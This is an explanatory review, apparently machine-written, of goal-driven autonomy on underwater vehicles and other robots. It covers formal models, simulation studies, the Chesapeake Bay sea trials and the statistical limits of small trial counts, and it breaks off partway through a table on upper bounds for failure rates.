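# Goal-driven autonomy on physical robots: safety and reliability from simulation to real vehicles

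## What a goal-driven agent does, and what changes on a vehicle

Goal-driven autonomy (GDA) is a design for software agents that can change their own goals during a task. A GDA agent predicts what it should observe if its plan is working, compares that prediction with what its sensors report, looks for a cause when the two differ, and may then set itself a new goal. GDA is part of goal reasoning, the study of agents that deliberate about which goals to pursue as well as how to reach them. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced GDA with an agent for simulated naval scenarios. Most later GDA agents have also run in simulators, and few have controlled a real vehicle, where a wrong goal can lead to a collision or the loss of the vehicle.

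### From a ping to a new goal

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV, also called an unmanned underwater vehicle, or UUV) is surveying a patch of seabed, as it would when looking for mines. Its operator has given it three goals: reach a start point, survey the region, and return to the launch point. Partway through the survey, the vehicle detects an active sonar ping, a pulse of sound that another vessel sends out to find objects under water. The plan included no prediction of a ping. The scenario comes from sea trials that Wilson, McMahon and colleagues ran with a small AUV. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes how the agent on board responds, following the four steps of the GDA cycle.

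1. Discrepancy detection. The agent compares the state it expected with the state it observes. Facts must match exactly, while numbers such as depth may differ within a tolerance. A ping is a fact that the expected state did not contain, so the agent records a discrepancy.
2. Explanation. The agent searches for an event that would account for the discrepancy. "Explanation" here means an internal hypothesis about a cause, not a message to the operator. For a ping, the hypothesis is that a hostile vessel is within range.
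3. Goal formulation. A rule connects a hostile vessel with the goal of reaching a safe point, and gives that goal a high priority.
4. Goal management. The agent ranks its pending goals and passes the top one to the planner. The survey waits while the AUV retreats.

Engine noise without a ping is also a discrepancy. The agent explains it as a nearby vessel, but no rule attaches a new goal to that explanation, so the survey continues. When the pinging stops, the agent infers that the hostile vessel has gone and resumes the survey, although a vessel that had merely switched off its sonar would produce the same silence.

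The retreat is a self-selected goal because the operator never gave it. But the engineers decided beforehand that the agent should respond to a ping by retreating, and they wrote the rule. The agent only works out whether the rule's condition holds.

### The formal model

Aha writes the agent's model of its environment as

M = (S, A, E, γ)

where S is a set of states, A the actions open to the agent, and E the outside events, such as the arrival of another vessel. The transition function γ: S × (A ∪ E) → 2^S takes a state together with an action or an event and returns the set of states that might follow. It returns a set because the same action can turn out in more than one way. Aha does not assume that M is complete or correct. His states are also belief states: s stands for what the agent takes to be true, which may differ from what is true.

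The planner receives the current state s, a goal g and the model M. It returns a plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, which is a sequence of actions, and a sequence of expectations χ = ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩, where χᵢ describes the states the agent expects after action aᵢ. If aᵢ is one leg of the survey, χᵢ might be that the vehicle is at the end of that leg, at its set depth, with no sonar contact. After aᵢ, the agent checks its observations against χᵢ. Any mismatch is a discrepancy d. The agent hypothesises an explanation e from d and the states before and after the action. It then formulates a new goal g′ from d, e and the new state, and adds it to the set of pending goals.

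In this notation, e is a member of E, so in the basic cycle the agent can attribute a discrepancy only to something in its event model, the list of outside events it can reason about and their effects. If the real cause is missing from the list, the agent finds a wrong explanation or none. Aha reports that some later methods loosen this restriction by revising the agent's assumptions about the initial state or by learning new models from past surprises.

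A compact way to describe the change of goal comes from Michael Cox, whose formalism Aha adopts. A goal transformation function

β(s, g) → g′

takes the current state and the current goal and returns a goal, possibly the same one. Cox builds β out of a set Δ of simple operations on goals, among them deleting a goal, replacing it with a subgoal, and leaving it alone. The agent selects a sequence of operations δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ from Δ and applies them in turn, so that g′ = δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(g))). For the AUV, β applied to "ping heard" and "survey the region" returns "reach the safe point". An agent that cannot change its goals is the special case in which β returns g in every state.

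### A new plan or a new goal

The function β also distinguishes changing goals from replanning. When an agent replans, β returns the old goal and only the plan, π, changes. If β returns a different goal, the plan has to change as well.

Between carrying on and changing the goal there are several intermediate responses. In 2014 Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, laid them out with a vehicle that must travel from x to y through a current that differs from the forecast. The current pushes it off its path. A soft limit surrounds the preferred path, and a hard limit, which the vehicle should not cross, lies further out. The agent has these choices:

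- It can adjust its expectations, by widening the soft limit to fit the track it is actually following.
- It can repair the plan, for instance by allowing more time or choosing behaviours that suit the current.
- It can plan again from scratch, as it might if an obstacle lay on the route.
- It can defer the goal until conditions improve.
- It can drop the goal and formulate another.

An agent that adjusts its expectations will ignore any later deviation within the wider limit, so even this response, which looks like the mildest of these, carries a risk. Changing the goal departs furthest from the operator's instruction, so some designs try replanning first. In an air-combat agent that Aha describes, certain discrepancies first trigger a search for another plan for the current goal, and the agent needs a new goal only if the planner finds none.

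Roberts and colleagues arranged these choices in a goal lifecycle, a richer process model than GDA. A goal passes through modes: formulated, selected, expanded (the planner has found ways to reach it), committed (the agent has picked one of them), dispatched for execution, and finished. An event during execution can send it back to an earlier mode. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) presents the newest version, for simulated vehicles. It uses the same planning method to formulate goals and to plan for them, breaking each task into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. The agent keeps its goals in a stack and always selects the top one. A newly formulated goal goes on top, and the goal it displaces waits until the new one is finished. Each goal has a test for success and a test for whether it has become unachievable,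 so the agent can drop it before the plan runs out. The designer sets priorities by ordering the formulation rules, because the agent acts on the first rule whose conditions hold.

Some goals should never enter this competition. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes transient goals, such as a car's destination, from invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, which the vehicle must satisfy throughout. In the AUV example, survey and retreat are both transient. A lower layer of software handles collision avoidance and keeps running whichever goal the agent pursues.

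In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) dispute that a vehicle needs a separate goal reasoner. Their designer assigns costs to bad events and gives the agent one permanent goal, to minimise total cost. For a navy ship guarding cargo vessels, a move costs 1, losing the ship costs 40, and losing a cargo vessel costs 80. The planner samples many possible worlds that fit the observations so far, plans ahead in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. When the evidence changes, the lowest-cost action changes too, so the ship appears from outside to have changed its goal. They add that GDA agents depend on hand-written goals and rules.

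That last point is fair, as the rule about pings shows, although someone also has to write the cost function. The objection concerns architecture and does little to ease the safety problem, because a vehicle that minimises a cost function also changes course without orders, based on a belief about the world and a model of what might happen in it. An explicit goal does have one practical advantage, because engineers can log it, forbid it or try to prove something about it.

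### The layers of a real vehicle

The formal model assumes that observations of the sea have already been converted into facts such as "active ping". On a real AUV, several layers of hardware and software do this conversion, and further layers turn the chosen plan into motion. A simulator replaces some of these layers and leaves others as they are.

| Layer | On the vehicle | In a simulator |
|---|---|---|
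| Sensors | Sonar and other instruments respond to the water, with noise and gaps | A program computes readings from a simulated world |
| State estimate | Software combines readings into position, speed, heading and depth | The simulator can pass on its own exact values |
| Symbolic facts | Thresholds and classifiers turn signals into statements such as "active ping" | The designer can supply the statement directly |
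| Goal reasoner | Runs the GDA cycle | The same program can run unchanged |
| Planner | Produces actions and expectations | The same program can run unchanged |
| Reactive controller | Sets heading, speed and depth, and steers around obstacles | The same program, or a simpler stand-in |
| Actuators and hull | Propeller and fins work against real water | Equations of motion, with chosen values for buoyancy and acceleration |

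The AUV in Aha's account is an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle that weighs 19 kilograms and has a top speed of about 2 metres per second. Its own console software processes the raw sensor data, and a central message server, MOOSDB, holds the results as named variables. The GDA agent runs on a dedicated single-core processor and reads its state from MOOSDB. It sends commands to a reactive controller, IvP Helm, which weighs the active behaviours against one another to choose a heading, speed and depth. The simulator also connects through MOOSDB, so the same variables can come from the vehicle or from simulation software, and the goal reasoner handles them in the same way.

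This arrangement is convenient for testing because engineers can debug the agent on land and then install it. However, a simulated test exercises the goal reasoner and the planner thoroughly but may barely test the layers that supply their information about the world. Testing in the water doesn't necessarily close this gap. In the trials behind the opening example, the vehicle was real, but the intruding vessel and its pings were simulated.

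The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the real machine. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator whose simplifications show where such a gap can come from. It models an AUV that listens for tagged fish off the coast of Georgia. At the real site, the range at which a receiver can detect a tag varies with conditions in the water, but the simulator fixes it at two grid units and keeps the fish still. The simulator does include remoras, fish that attach themselves to the hull, and halves the vehicle's speed for each one. The team knew to include remoras because they had already affected real deployments, but it could not have learned this way about a hazard that no one had yet met.

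Kondrakunta and colleagues report that they had built the top layer of their system, which reasons about goals, and the bottom layer, which controls motion. The hardest layer, which sits between them and handles uncertainty, was still future work. At the time of writing, their AUVs at sea ran only the control software, and the goal reasoner ran only in simulation. The missing layer has to turn noisy measurements into definite facts, and if it makes an error, the goal reasoner receives a false fact with nothing to mark it as wrong.

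### Why designers want self-selected goals

An underwater vehicle would have little need to change its own goals if an operator could watch it at all times and change them instead. Constant monitoring is often impossible under water. According to Aha, contact can be lost for weeks, and the sonar on most autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) gives only limited information about what is nearby. The AUVs that Kondrakunta and colleagues deploy surface to communicate, either on a schedule or when an interruption forces them to. Surfacing to ask for orders is sometimes the right response, but it is also a change of goal, and a poor one when a nearby vessel is hunting for the AUV.

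Designers can't practically specify, before launch, the right goal for every state the vehicle might encounter. That would take a complete function F: S → G, in Aha's notation, which would reduce goal reasoning to looking up an entry in a table. The table would be too large, because twenty yes-or-no facts already give more than a million combinations, and a vehicle's state also contains continuous quantities such as position and battery charge. Rizzo and colleagues add that the agent sees only part of its environment, that its actions have uncertain effects, and that other agents change the world while it works.

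In *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) list the questions that a single intruding vessel raises for a mine-surveying AUV. The AUV would have to consider whether it is in danger of collision, whether it needs a better estimate of the vessel's position and velocity, and whether it should try to identify the vessel. It would also have to consider how much risk that manoeuvre would add and whether it would have enough power left to finish the survey. The answers depend on one another and change from minute to minute.

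In their model, each goal corresponds to one predefined task, and each task to predefined behaviours. The agent selects its own goals only in the sense that it chooses which tasks to do and in what order; it never invents a new kind of task. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* treats the richness of the set of goals an agent can pursue as a measure of its autonomy, and these vehicles have rather little by that measure. A small set of goals makes the system easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose the right goal at the right time.

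Three problems make that choice hard to trust. A sensing error can create a false discrepancy or hide a real one, so a goal reasoner that works as designed can still choose the wrong goal. The agent cannot correctly explain an unmodelled hazard, one missing from both its event model and the simulator, and simulated tests cannot reveal the omission. Verification is also hard, because engineers must show before launch that the agent will choose acceptable goals in situations they could not list. Aha, who has spent much of his career building such agents, calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained".

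## What simulation studies found, and what the simulators left out

Engineers test goal-driven agents in simulators because a wrong goal does no damage there and they can repeat a scenario hundreds of times with small changes. Four simulation studies from 2010 to 2022, covering navy ships, fighter aircraft and AUVs, each report some advantage for an agent that can change its goals. How much we can learn about safety from these results depends on which agents the researchers chose for comparison and what assumptions they built into their simulators.

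### ARTUE in a navy simulation

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* introduced GDA with an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which controlled a ship in the TAO Sandbox, a navy training simulation. McKenney and Ruml describe the three test scenarios. In Scouting, the ship is identifying nearby vessels when a hidden submarine attacks, and ARTUE adds the goal of finding and destroying it. In Iceberg, the ship is carrying cargo when a severe storm hits, and ARTUE adds the goals of seeking shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship. In SubHunt, the ship hunts a submarine and also has to sweep the mines the submarine lays. As in the AUV example, hand-written rules supply the new goals and their priorities.

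The 2010 paper reports that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components was necessary. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) added a second simulator, the strategy game Battle of Survival. The agent in that game gathered resources, escorted a harvesting unit past hidden enemies and explored terrain where some routes were blocked. It did better than both an agent that planned once and one that replanned but kept its initial goal.

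All these scenarios contain a surprise that makes the initial goal poor or at least incomplete, so an agent that can't adopt another goal is bound to do badly. The comparison shows that changing goals helps when the situation calls for it and a designer has supplied a suitable rule. For safety, it would also be useful to know how often the agent abandons a goal it should have kept, which these scenarios were not designed to measure.

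### Air combat against a scripted opponent

The Tactical Battle Manager controls unmanned aircraft that fly as wingmen to a human pilot. The aircraft fight at long range, with missiles that reach about 50 kilometres. According to Aha, the agent represents a goal as a set of preferred values, g = ⟨pref₁, …, prefₘ⟩. Each value, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the agent aims to satisfy one desire, such as keeping itself safe or disrupting enemy movements. Seven detectors check for discrepancies, including an unexpected missile, an enemy on the flank, low fuel and an enemy that has become easy to attack.

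The main test used AFSIM, a detailed air-combat simulator, with four aircraft on each side. The researchers generated 100 starting positions by shifting each aircraft slightly from a standard formation, and ran each one twice, swapping sides the second time. A trial ended when one team had lost all its aircraft or after 20 minutes. The opponent, RIPR, was a scripted agent that former fighter pilots helped design. The Tactical Battle Manager won 165 of the 200 trials, lost 5 and drew 30, but its side still lost 224 of its 800 aircraft across all trials.

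The researchers also replaced parts of the agent with simpler versions and tested the full agent against each weakened one. The full agent won 127 trials and lost 50 against the version with all five parts simplified. Another version had only the missile detector switched on, and this test came closest to the question of goal change. The full agent changed its goals about five times as often as that version and beat it by 124 wins to 53. Karneeb, Floyd and colleagues (2018) also report that detecting and responding to discrepancies improved mission success in an ablation study, a test that removes or weakens components one by one.

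These results support the idea that noticing surprises helps. They explain less about why the agent beat RIPR so heavily, because the version with all five parts simplified also beat RIPR, by 133 wins to 23. Part of the reason may be that the agent tests each candidate plan in a faster, simplified copy of AFSIM, the simulator that runs the fight, before choosing one. No real aircraft could carry a forecasting program that matches the real world so closely.

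Fighter pilots later led teams of one to three of these simulated aircraft and reported that the agent reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions. This is useful evidence about working with such an agent, but the pilots were also flying in AFSIM.

### Two AUVs in Boston Harbor

The Boston Harbor study by Wilson and Aha covers a harder problem than the earlier tests. Their previous AUV agent reacted to each surprise by choosing a single next goal. It did not estimate the resources that goal would require and could not tell whether enough time would remain for the rest of the mission. The new agent chooses a sequence of goals at once, weighing their rewards against the resources they require.

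In the mission, two AUVs search a square kilometre of the harbour for mines. They must survey three regions, then return to scan each mine-like object they find. They may also wait in place until a danger passes, surface to send a message, or gather better data on a nearby vessel. Two simulated surface vessels move through the area, either crossing it on a fixed heading like a ferry or wandering between random points like a fishing boat.

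#### Goals as an orienteering problem

In the sport of orienteering with a time limit, competitors can't reach every checkpoint, so they choose which ones to visit and in what order. Wilson and Aha give the agent the same problem, with tasks in place of checkpoints. It selects a subset T′ of the available tasks, and an order for them, so as to

maximise Σ r(T), subject to Σ cᵢ(T) < Bᵢ for each budget i,

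where both sums run over the tasks in T′. Here r(T) is the reward for a task, cᵢ(T) is its cost of type i, including the cost of getting there, and Bᵢ is the budget for that cost. The study has two budgets, one for time and one for risk.

The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of tasks. Ten tasks already give one vehicle nearly ten million ways to choose and order them, before the planner divides them between two vehicles. Timing also matters, because a region that is safe now may have a ferry in it half an hour later. The agent can also choose to complete only a quarter, a half or three quarters of a survey, and it can't scan an object until a survey has found it.

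To estimate the risk and duration of travel, the agent scatters points at random across the harbour and links those within 50 metres of each other. It then searches this network for routes, weighting risk at 80% and time at 20%. Each of the two AUVs plans for the whole team. Both use the same model and the same sequence of random numbers, so they should reach the same plan as long as they have the same information.

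The risk score depends on the distance d, in metres, between an AUV and a surface vessel. It starts at 150 metres and rises in a straight line to 100 points per second at zero distance:

risk per second = 100 × (1 − d/150), for d below 150.

The AUVs had a time budget of four hours and a risk budget of 1,000 points. An AUV 75 metres from a vessel would accumulate 50 points per second and use up the risk budget in 20 seconds. A vessel travelling at 5 metres per second directly over a stationary AUV would add 3,000 points.

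#### What the comparison found

Exact solution of such a problem takes too long, so Wilson and Aha compared four methods that search for a good sequence within ten seconds:

- GRASP inserts randomly chosen tasks at the cheapest point in the sequence until no more fit the budgets, then swaps in omitted tasks where that raises the reward.
- A genetic algorithm keeps the best of a group of candidate sequences and recombines or alters the others.
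- Ant colony optimisation builds many sequences in parallel and favours links that have appeared in good ones.
- Bee colony optimisation improves a set of random sequences and spends extra effort on the promising ones.

The agents reconsidered their goals every three minutes, or sooner if a vehicle was out of its expected position or an AUV discovered a new object. Two other agents, used as baselines, started with a GRASP plan. One never replanned, and the other could replan its routes but not change its goals or their order.

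Averaged over five random variations of the mission, the agent that never replanned earned the highest reward, but it ignored the ships and exceeded the risk budget. Replanning without changing goals reduced the excess risk but did not eliminate it. Of the four goal-reasoning methods, only GRASP kept its average risk within 1,000 points, and it had the second-lowest reward of all six agents. The other three each earned less reward than the agent that never replanned, and none had lower risk than both baselines.

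Being able to change goals did not by itself make the vehicles safer, since three agents had that ability and benefited little from it. The search method made the difference, but Wilson and Aha do not establish which of its properties was responsible. They suggest that GRASP earned less because moving vessels kept invalidating its plans before it could finish them, though they did not test this.

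The result also shows that a plan can meet the risk budget when the agent makes it but exceed it when the AUVs carry it out. The formula limits the risk that the agent predicts for its chosen sequence, while the charts record the risk that the AUVs incurred. A wandering vessel may turn after the agent has made its plan. At 5 metres per second, it covers 900 metres in the three minutes between scheduled reviews, nearly the full width of the area.

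Five variations are very few for a conclusion about risk, and an average hides the worst case. For example, four missions at 600 points and one at 2,400 would average 960, which is within the budget. The scoring also counts reward and risk separately, so an AUV that passes dangerously close to a ship keeps the reward for its survey. A real collision could end the mission, and the agent that ignored the ships might then have earned very little.

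### Searching for fish at Gray's Reef

Kondrakunta and colleagues tested an agent at a simulated Gray's Reef. The agent uses MIDCA, a general architecture for agents that reason about their own goals. It had to find "hot spots", places where many tagged fish gather, in an area of 25 cells within 600 time steps. The team tried three search strategies. In structured search, the agent moves from cell to cell towards higher numbers of detected tags and backtracks when the numbers fall. In ergodic search, it treats the area as one space and divides its time according to where it expects to learn most. The third strategy uses ergodic search inside each cell and structured search between cells.

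Each strategy had 300 trials, with 100 starting points for each of three arrangements of hot spots. In every trial, the agent classified each of the 25 cells as a hot spot or not, for a total of 7,500 classifications per strategy. Recall is the share of real hot spots that the agent found, and precision is the share of its reported hot spots that were real. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

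The simulator attached remoras at random. In one condition the agent ignored them and lost speed. In the other it could formulate the goal of removing them, and it removed them by moving backwards.

| Search strategy | Recall, ignoring remoras | Recall, with goal formulation | F1, ignoring remoras | F1, with goal formulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.140 | 0.527 | 0.223 | 0.671 |
| Ergodic | 0.192 | 0.373 | 0.293 | 0.508 |
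| Combined | 0.152 | 0.566 | 0.241 | 0.702 |

Goal formulation more than doubled the F1 score of two strategies and raised the third by nearly three quarters. The best strategy still missed over 40% of the hot spots. Overall accuracy was 0.916, but an agent that always answered "no" would have scored about 0.83 because most cells contain no hot spot.

Much of the improvement comes from the baseline having no way to deal with a remora. A controller with one built-in rule, to move backwards whenever speed drops for no apparent reason, might have done as well. The comparison therefore shows that the vehicle should respond to remoras, but not whether it needs to reason about goals to do so.

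A later experiment in the same study comes closer to that question. It added currents, which push the vehicle off course, and blockades, which close the way to a neighbouring cell. After each anomaly, the agent checked which of its goals were affected and either selected another survey goal or formulated a goal to deal with the problem. It removed a remora before continuing, because a remora slows every survey, but it responded to a blockade by surveying somewhere else, because a blockade closes only one route. With all three kinds of anomaly present, this agent reached an F1 score of 0.872, compared with 0.697 for an agent that always selected another goal and 0.765 for one that always dealt with the anomaly first. All three agents could respond to anomalies, so the difference reflects how they chose their responses.

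This test covered only one arrangement of fish, with a single hot spot. Another agent, facing only remoras, reached 0.979 on the same arrangement. It used rules about which search strategy to choose in corner cells and which in central ones, and a human expert had written those rules after looking at results from the same simulator. Kondrakunta and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may not hold in a changing environment.

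### Why the omissions matter

Each team simplified its world in a different place.

| Study | What the simulation simplified or left out | What a real vehicle has to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| ARTUE | The ships are units in a training program | Machinery that responds late, wears out or fails |
| Tactical Battle Manager | The briefing about the agent's own team is always correct, and teammates pool what they detect | Outdated information about friendly aircraft, and lost radio links |
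| Boston Harbor | The AUVs always know each vessel's position, heading and speed, and can always communicate; the map is mainly two-dimensional | Uncertain sonar contacts, long silences between vehicles, and differences in depth |
| Gray's Reef | The fish stay still, and the receiver has a fixed range | Moving fish, and a range that changes with the water |

Some of these choices were deliberate. Wilson and Aha had a simulation of sonar detection but left it out so that sensing problems would not confuse the test of the goal reasoner. This was good experimental practice, because if the AUVs had relied on simulated sonar and come too close to a ferry, the researchers could not easily have told whether the sonar or the choice of goals was the cause. Since the vehicles had perfect information about the ferry, a close approach can be attributed to the reasoning or to movements that no one could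 have predicted.

The same choice weakens the study as evidence of safety. The chance that an agent picks a bad goal has two parts:

P(bad goal) = P(bad goal | facts right) × P(facts right) + P(bad goal | facts wrong) × P(facts wrong)

A simulation that supplies perfect facts measures only how often the agent chooses a bad goal when its facts are right. As a hypothetical example, if an agent chooses badly 1% of the time when its facts are right and 50% of the time when they are wrong, and its facts are wrong 10% of the time, it would choose badly 5.9% of the time overall. That is almost six times the rate in simulation, and about 85% of those errors would come from conditions the simulation excluded.

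Failure in simulation therefore predicts real-world performance better than success does. Three of the four methods tested in the simulated Boston Harbor took on too much risk even with perfect knowledge of the ships, and there is little reason to expect them to do better with worse information. GRASP, the fourth, passed, but it had the same perfect knowledge and still needs to pass a test with less accurate information.

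A failure that occurs once in 1,000 missions has about an 18% chance of appearing in 200 trials, the number that the air-combat test used. With five trials, as in Boston Harbor, even a failure that occurs once in ten missions would probably not appear. Running more trials would solve this problem, but only for failures that the simulator can produce.

### The objection that a planner is enough

Wheeler Ruml and his students at the University of New Hampshire question what the ARTUE experiments prove even within the simulator. In 2017 Paredes and Ruml, in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, argued that an online planner, one that plans again after every step, could handle the same scenarios without a separate component for goals. Their planner uses hindsight optimisation, the sampling method that McKenney and Ruml later gave to their navy ship. For each possible action a in state s, it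 calculates

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + (1/N) Σ plancost(s′, wᵢ)

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, s′ is the state that follows, and each wᵢ is one of the N sampled worlds. Nothing is hidden in a sampled world, so an ordinary planner can work out the cheapest way to continue. The agent takes the action with the lowest Q.

They tested it in Harvester World, a grid game modelled on the three Battle of Survival scenarios. The agent earns 50 points for each food delivery and loses points for moving and for meeting an enemy. In one run the harvester was heading for distant food when it found some closer to home, and it took that back instead. In another it gave up on food that obstacles had cut off. In the escort runs it took a defender along before it had seen any enemy, because some of the sampled worlds contained an enemy nearby. The agent's objective stayed the same in all these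 runs.

The evidence was thin, with one run each for the food-gathering and exploration scenarios and ten for the escort. The agent also knew exactly how the enemy would behave. McKenney and Ruml tested the navy-ship planner more extensively, in 200 random worlds, each a seven-by-seven grid with four cargo ships and up to three submarines. This time the agent had a slightly wrong model of how submarines choose their targets. It still outperformed agents that patrolled a fixed rectangle or rushed to defend a ship under attack, and only a planner that could see every submarine did better. It also began to patrol without being told to.

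McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE in their grid world or their planner in the TAO Sandbox, so the experiments don't show which is better. Their logical point holds without that comparison. ARTUE did worse when its designers removed the goal-reasoning component, which shows that ARTUE depends on the component but is little evidence that other designs need it. Similarly, a petrol engine built with a carburettor stops working without it, but other engines use fuel injection instead.

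#### What the goal-reasoning side can answer

Aha does not address Ruml's group directly. His argument against a complete table of goals does not apply to a planner with a cost function, which can evaluate situations that nobody listed. He also accepts that one can see goal reasoning as a way of monitoring plans, which is close to Ruml's view.

The amount of computation required is a better answer. In the navy-ship experiment, the planner looked five steps ahead, and the world did not change while it planned. The AUVs in Boston Harbor had ten seconds to plan up to four hours of continuous movement among moving ships. Wilson and Aha made that manageable by having the planner choose among a few predefined tasks and leaving the detailed steering to other software. Paredes and Ruml concede that a single planner may not cope with a problem as large as an emergency response, and suggest using several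 planners at different levels, where the actions of each planner become goals for the one below it.

By that point, the two positions differ little. The Boston Harbor agent maximises a fixed reward within fixed budgets, so it fits Ruml's description of a planner with one objective, even though Wilson and Aha call it a goal reasoner.

Whether an agent weighs a danger as a penalty or treats it as a limit matters more for safety than the choice of architecture. In the navy-ship experiment, losing the agent's own ship carries a penalty. McKenney and Ruml expect the agent to sacrifice the ship if that is the only way to save a cargo vessel in the last step, because losing the cargo vessel carries a larger penalty. That may be what a navy wants. But any danger treated this way becomes acceptable when the expected gain is large enough, and an engineer can't tell from the list of penalties when that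 will happen. A budget such as the one in Boston Harbor rules out plans that would exceed it, whatever their reward, but it relies on the agent's own predictions.

The two designs may also differ when their model of the world is incomplete. The planner never samples a danger that is missing from its model, while a GDA agent may detect that something unexpected has happened, even if it can't explain why. Designers could give a planner a similar ability by having it check for observations that none of its sampled worlds can account for.

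### Measuring how well a simulator predicts

Researchers can measure a simulator's accuracy by running the same agents on the same missions in simulation and on the vehicle. The correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores indicates whether the simulator identifies the better agents. The average difference between those scores indicates whether the simulator overestimates performance.

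A designer choosing between GRASP and a genetic algorithm mainly needs simulated and real scores to correlate well, but someone who has to approve a risk limit needs to know the difference between them. A simulator can rank agents perfectly and still understate the danger. If every agent incurred twice as much risk in the real harbour as in the simulated one, the correlation would be perfect, but an agent that scored 900 in simulation would score 1,800 in the real harbour, far over the budget. Wilson and Aha report only simulated scores for their six agents, so neither the correlation nor the difference is available for Boston Harbor.

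Aha reports a small paired comparison for the earlier, single-goal AUV agent, which retreats from sonar pings. The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and then in all six trials in the water. This agreement is encouraging, but a correlation can't be calculated because every score was perfect. The samples are also small, so at 95% confidence, 25 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%, and six out of six with a rate as low as 61%.

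Aha also reports that the simulator's settings for buoyancy and acceleration match the vehicle's behaviour in field trials. This is direct evidence for how the simulator models the hull and its movement, but not for how it models the detection of other vessels, because the water trials had no real intruder.

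## Trials on real vehicles and laboratory robots

In 2013 Aha wrote of goal reasoning that "no mature application of it yet exists", and gave the control of unmanned vehicles as an example of a missing application. By 2018 his group at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) had run a GDA agent on an AUV in Chesapeake Bay. Other physical evidence comes from laboratory robots, a robot competition, and a deep-sea AUV whose new mission software resembles a GDA agent in some respects.

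### The Iver2 in Chesapeake Bay

The trials used the scenario in which a sonar ping interrupts a mine survey. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), who ran the trials, call the work preliminary and the scenario notional. According to Aha, the aim was to show that the agent could respond competently to basic events at sea.

The agent was adapted from ARTUE, which had controlled ships in a navy training simulation. The team kept the four steps of the GDA cycle but changed the programs that carried them out. The explanation step used DiscoverHistory, which searches for earlier events that would account for the agent's current observations. A new planner gave each expected quantity a range of acceptable values, so that ordinary noise would not count as a discrepancy.

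The agent's short description of its world contained the vehicle's location, depth, speed and heading, and two possible sonar reports, "engine noise" and "active pings". It also included two actions, travelling to a waypoint and surveying a region in parallel lines, and events through which the vehicle's console could report a change of state. The agent needed no separate action for retreating because it could use the travel action to reach the safe point.

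A program called iOceanServerComms connected the Iver2's console to MOOS-IvP, the marine robotics software that contains the message server and the reactive controller. Benjamin's *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP* lists the Iver2 among the vehicles that use this software, along with larger underwater vehicles, robotic kayaks and surface craft. So the goal reasoner was the new part, and it ran on top of control software that other teams were already using.

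The researchers set up the trials so that the AUV would always encounter a simulated surface vessel. The vessel started in the middle of the survey region, chose a heading towards one of two end regions, and waited long enough for the AUV to arrive before moving off. It emitted only engine noise in neutral trials and both engine noise and pings in hostile trials.

The team first ran 25 trials entirely in simulation, randomly varying the vessel's route and whether it was neutral or hostile. The agent responded correctly every time. The team then collected data from six trials in the water, three neutral and three hostile, with the AUV either at the surface or at a depth of 0.75 metres, and the agent again responded correctly in all of them. Aha shows the track from one hostile trial, in which the AUV went to the safe point and circled there until the vessel had left.

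The neutral trials test whether the agent retreats unnecessarily. An agent that fled from every unexpected sound would have passed all three hostile trials but failed all three neutral ones. The ARTUE scenarios had no comparable test.

### What was real and what was not

The water, hull, propulsion, navigation instruments and onboard computer were all real. Wilson and colleagues emphasise that the agent managed with the limited processing power typical of underwater vehicles. A simulation on a desktop computer would be weak evidence that it could do so.

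On a real vehicle, navigation errors could also have misled the agent. If the position estimate had drifted too far from the expected track, it would have created a false discrepancy unrelated to the intruder. Aha reports some noise, which the planner's ranges allowed for, but no significant drift, because the sea was calm and the missions were fairly short. The shallow depth may also have helped. A vehicle at the surface can receive satellite positioning signals, while one on a long, deep dive has to estimate its position from its own motion, and the errors build up.

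The hostile vessel, its noise and its pings existed only in software. The AUV "correctly detected" the pinging, in Aha's words, by receiving a ready-made fact. The trials did not test whether an underwater microphone and a classifier could distinguish a ping from the sounds of waves, animals and other boats, so they don't measure how often the vehicle would miss a real ping or respond to a false one.

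Simulating the intruder was sensible for the first trials, because the AUV could not have collided with it if the agent had chosen the wrong goal. But the trials don't show how the agent behaves near a real ship, whose engine noise, wake and course are not scripted.

Aha lists what the team left for later:

- real sensors, noise in the sensor models, and sources of interference at sea
- faults in the vehicle's hardware
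- several surface vessels at once
- mine-like objects that the AUV discovers during its survey
- more advanced motion, such as following another vehicle
- a larger set of goals, including patrolling, reporting to operators and gathering information about an object

The team also planned to estimate the time and energy each plan would require. By 2021 Wilson and Aha had worked on several of these items in a simulation of Boston Harbor, though not the sensing problems. They mention earlier in-water trials in the same part of the harbour, but do not say what software controlled the vehicles. They also report that designers found the previous agent's planning language burdensome for describing several quantities that change together over time, such as the risk from a moving ship.

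### How much a clean record can establish

A run of successes limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, and the limit depends on the number of trials. Suppose that the agent fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

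p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | n | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
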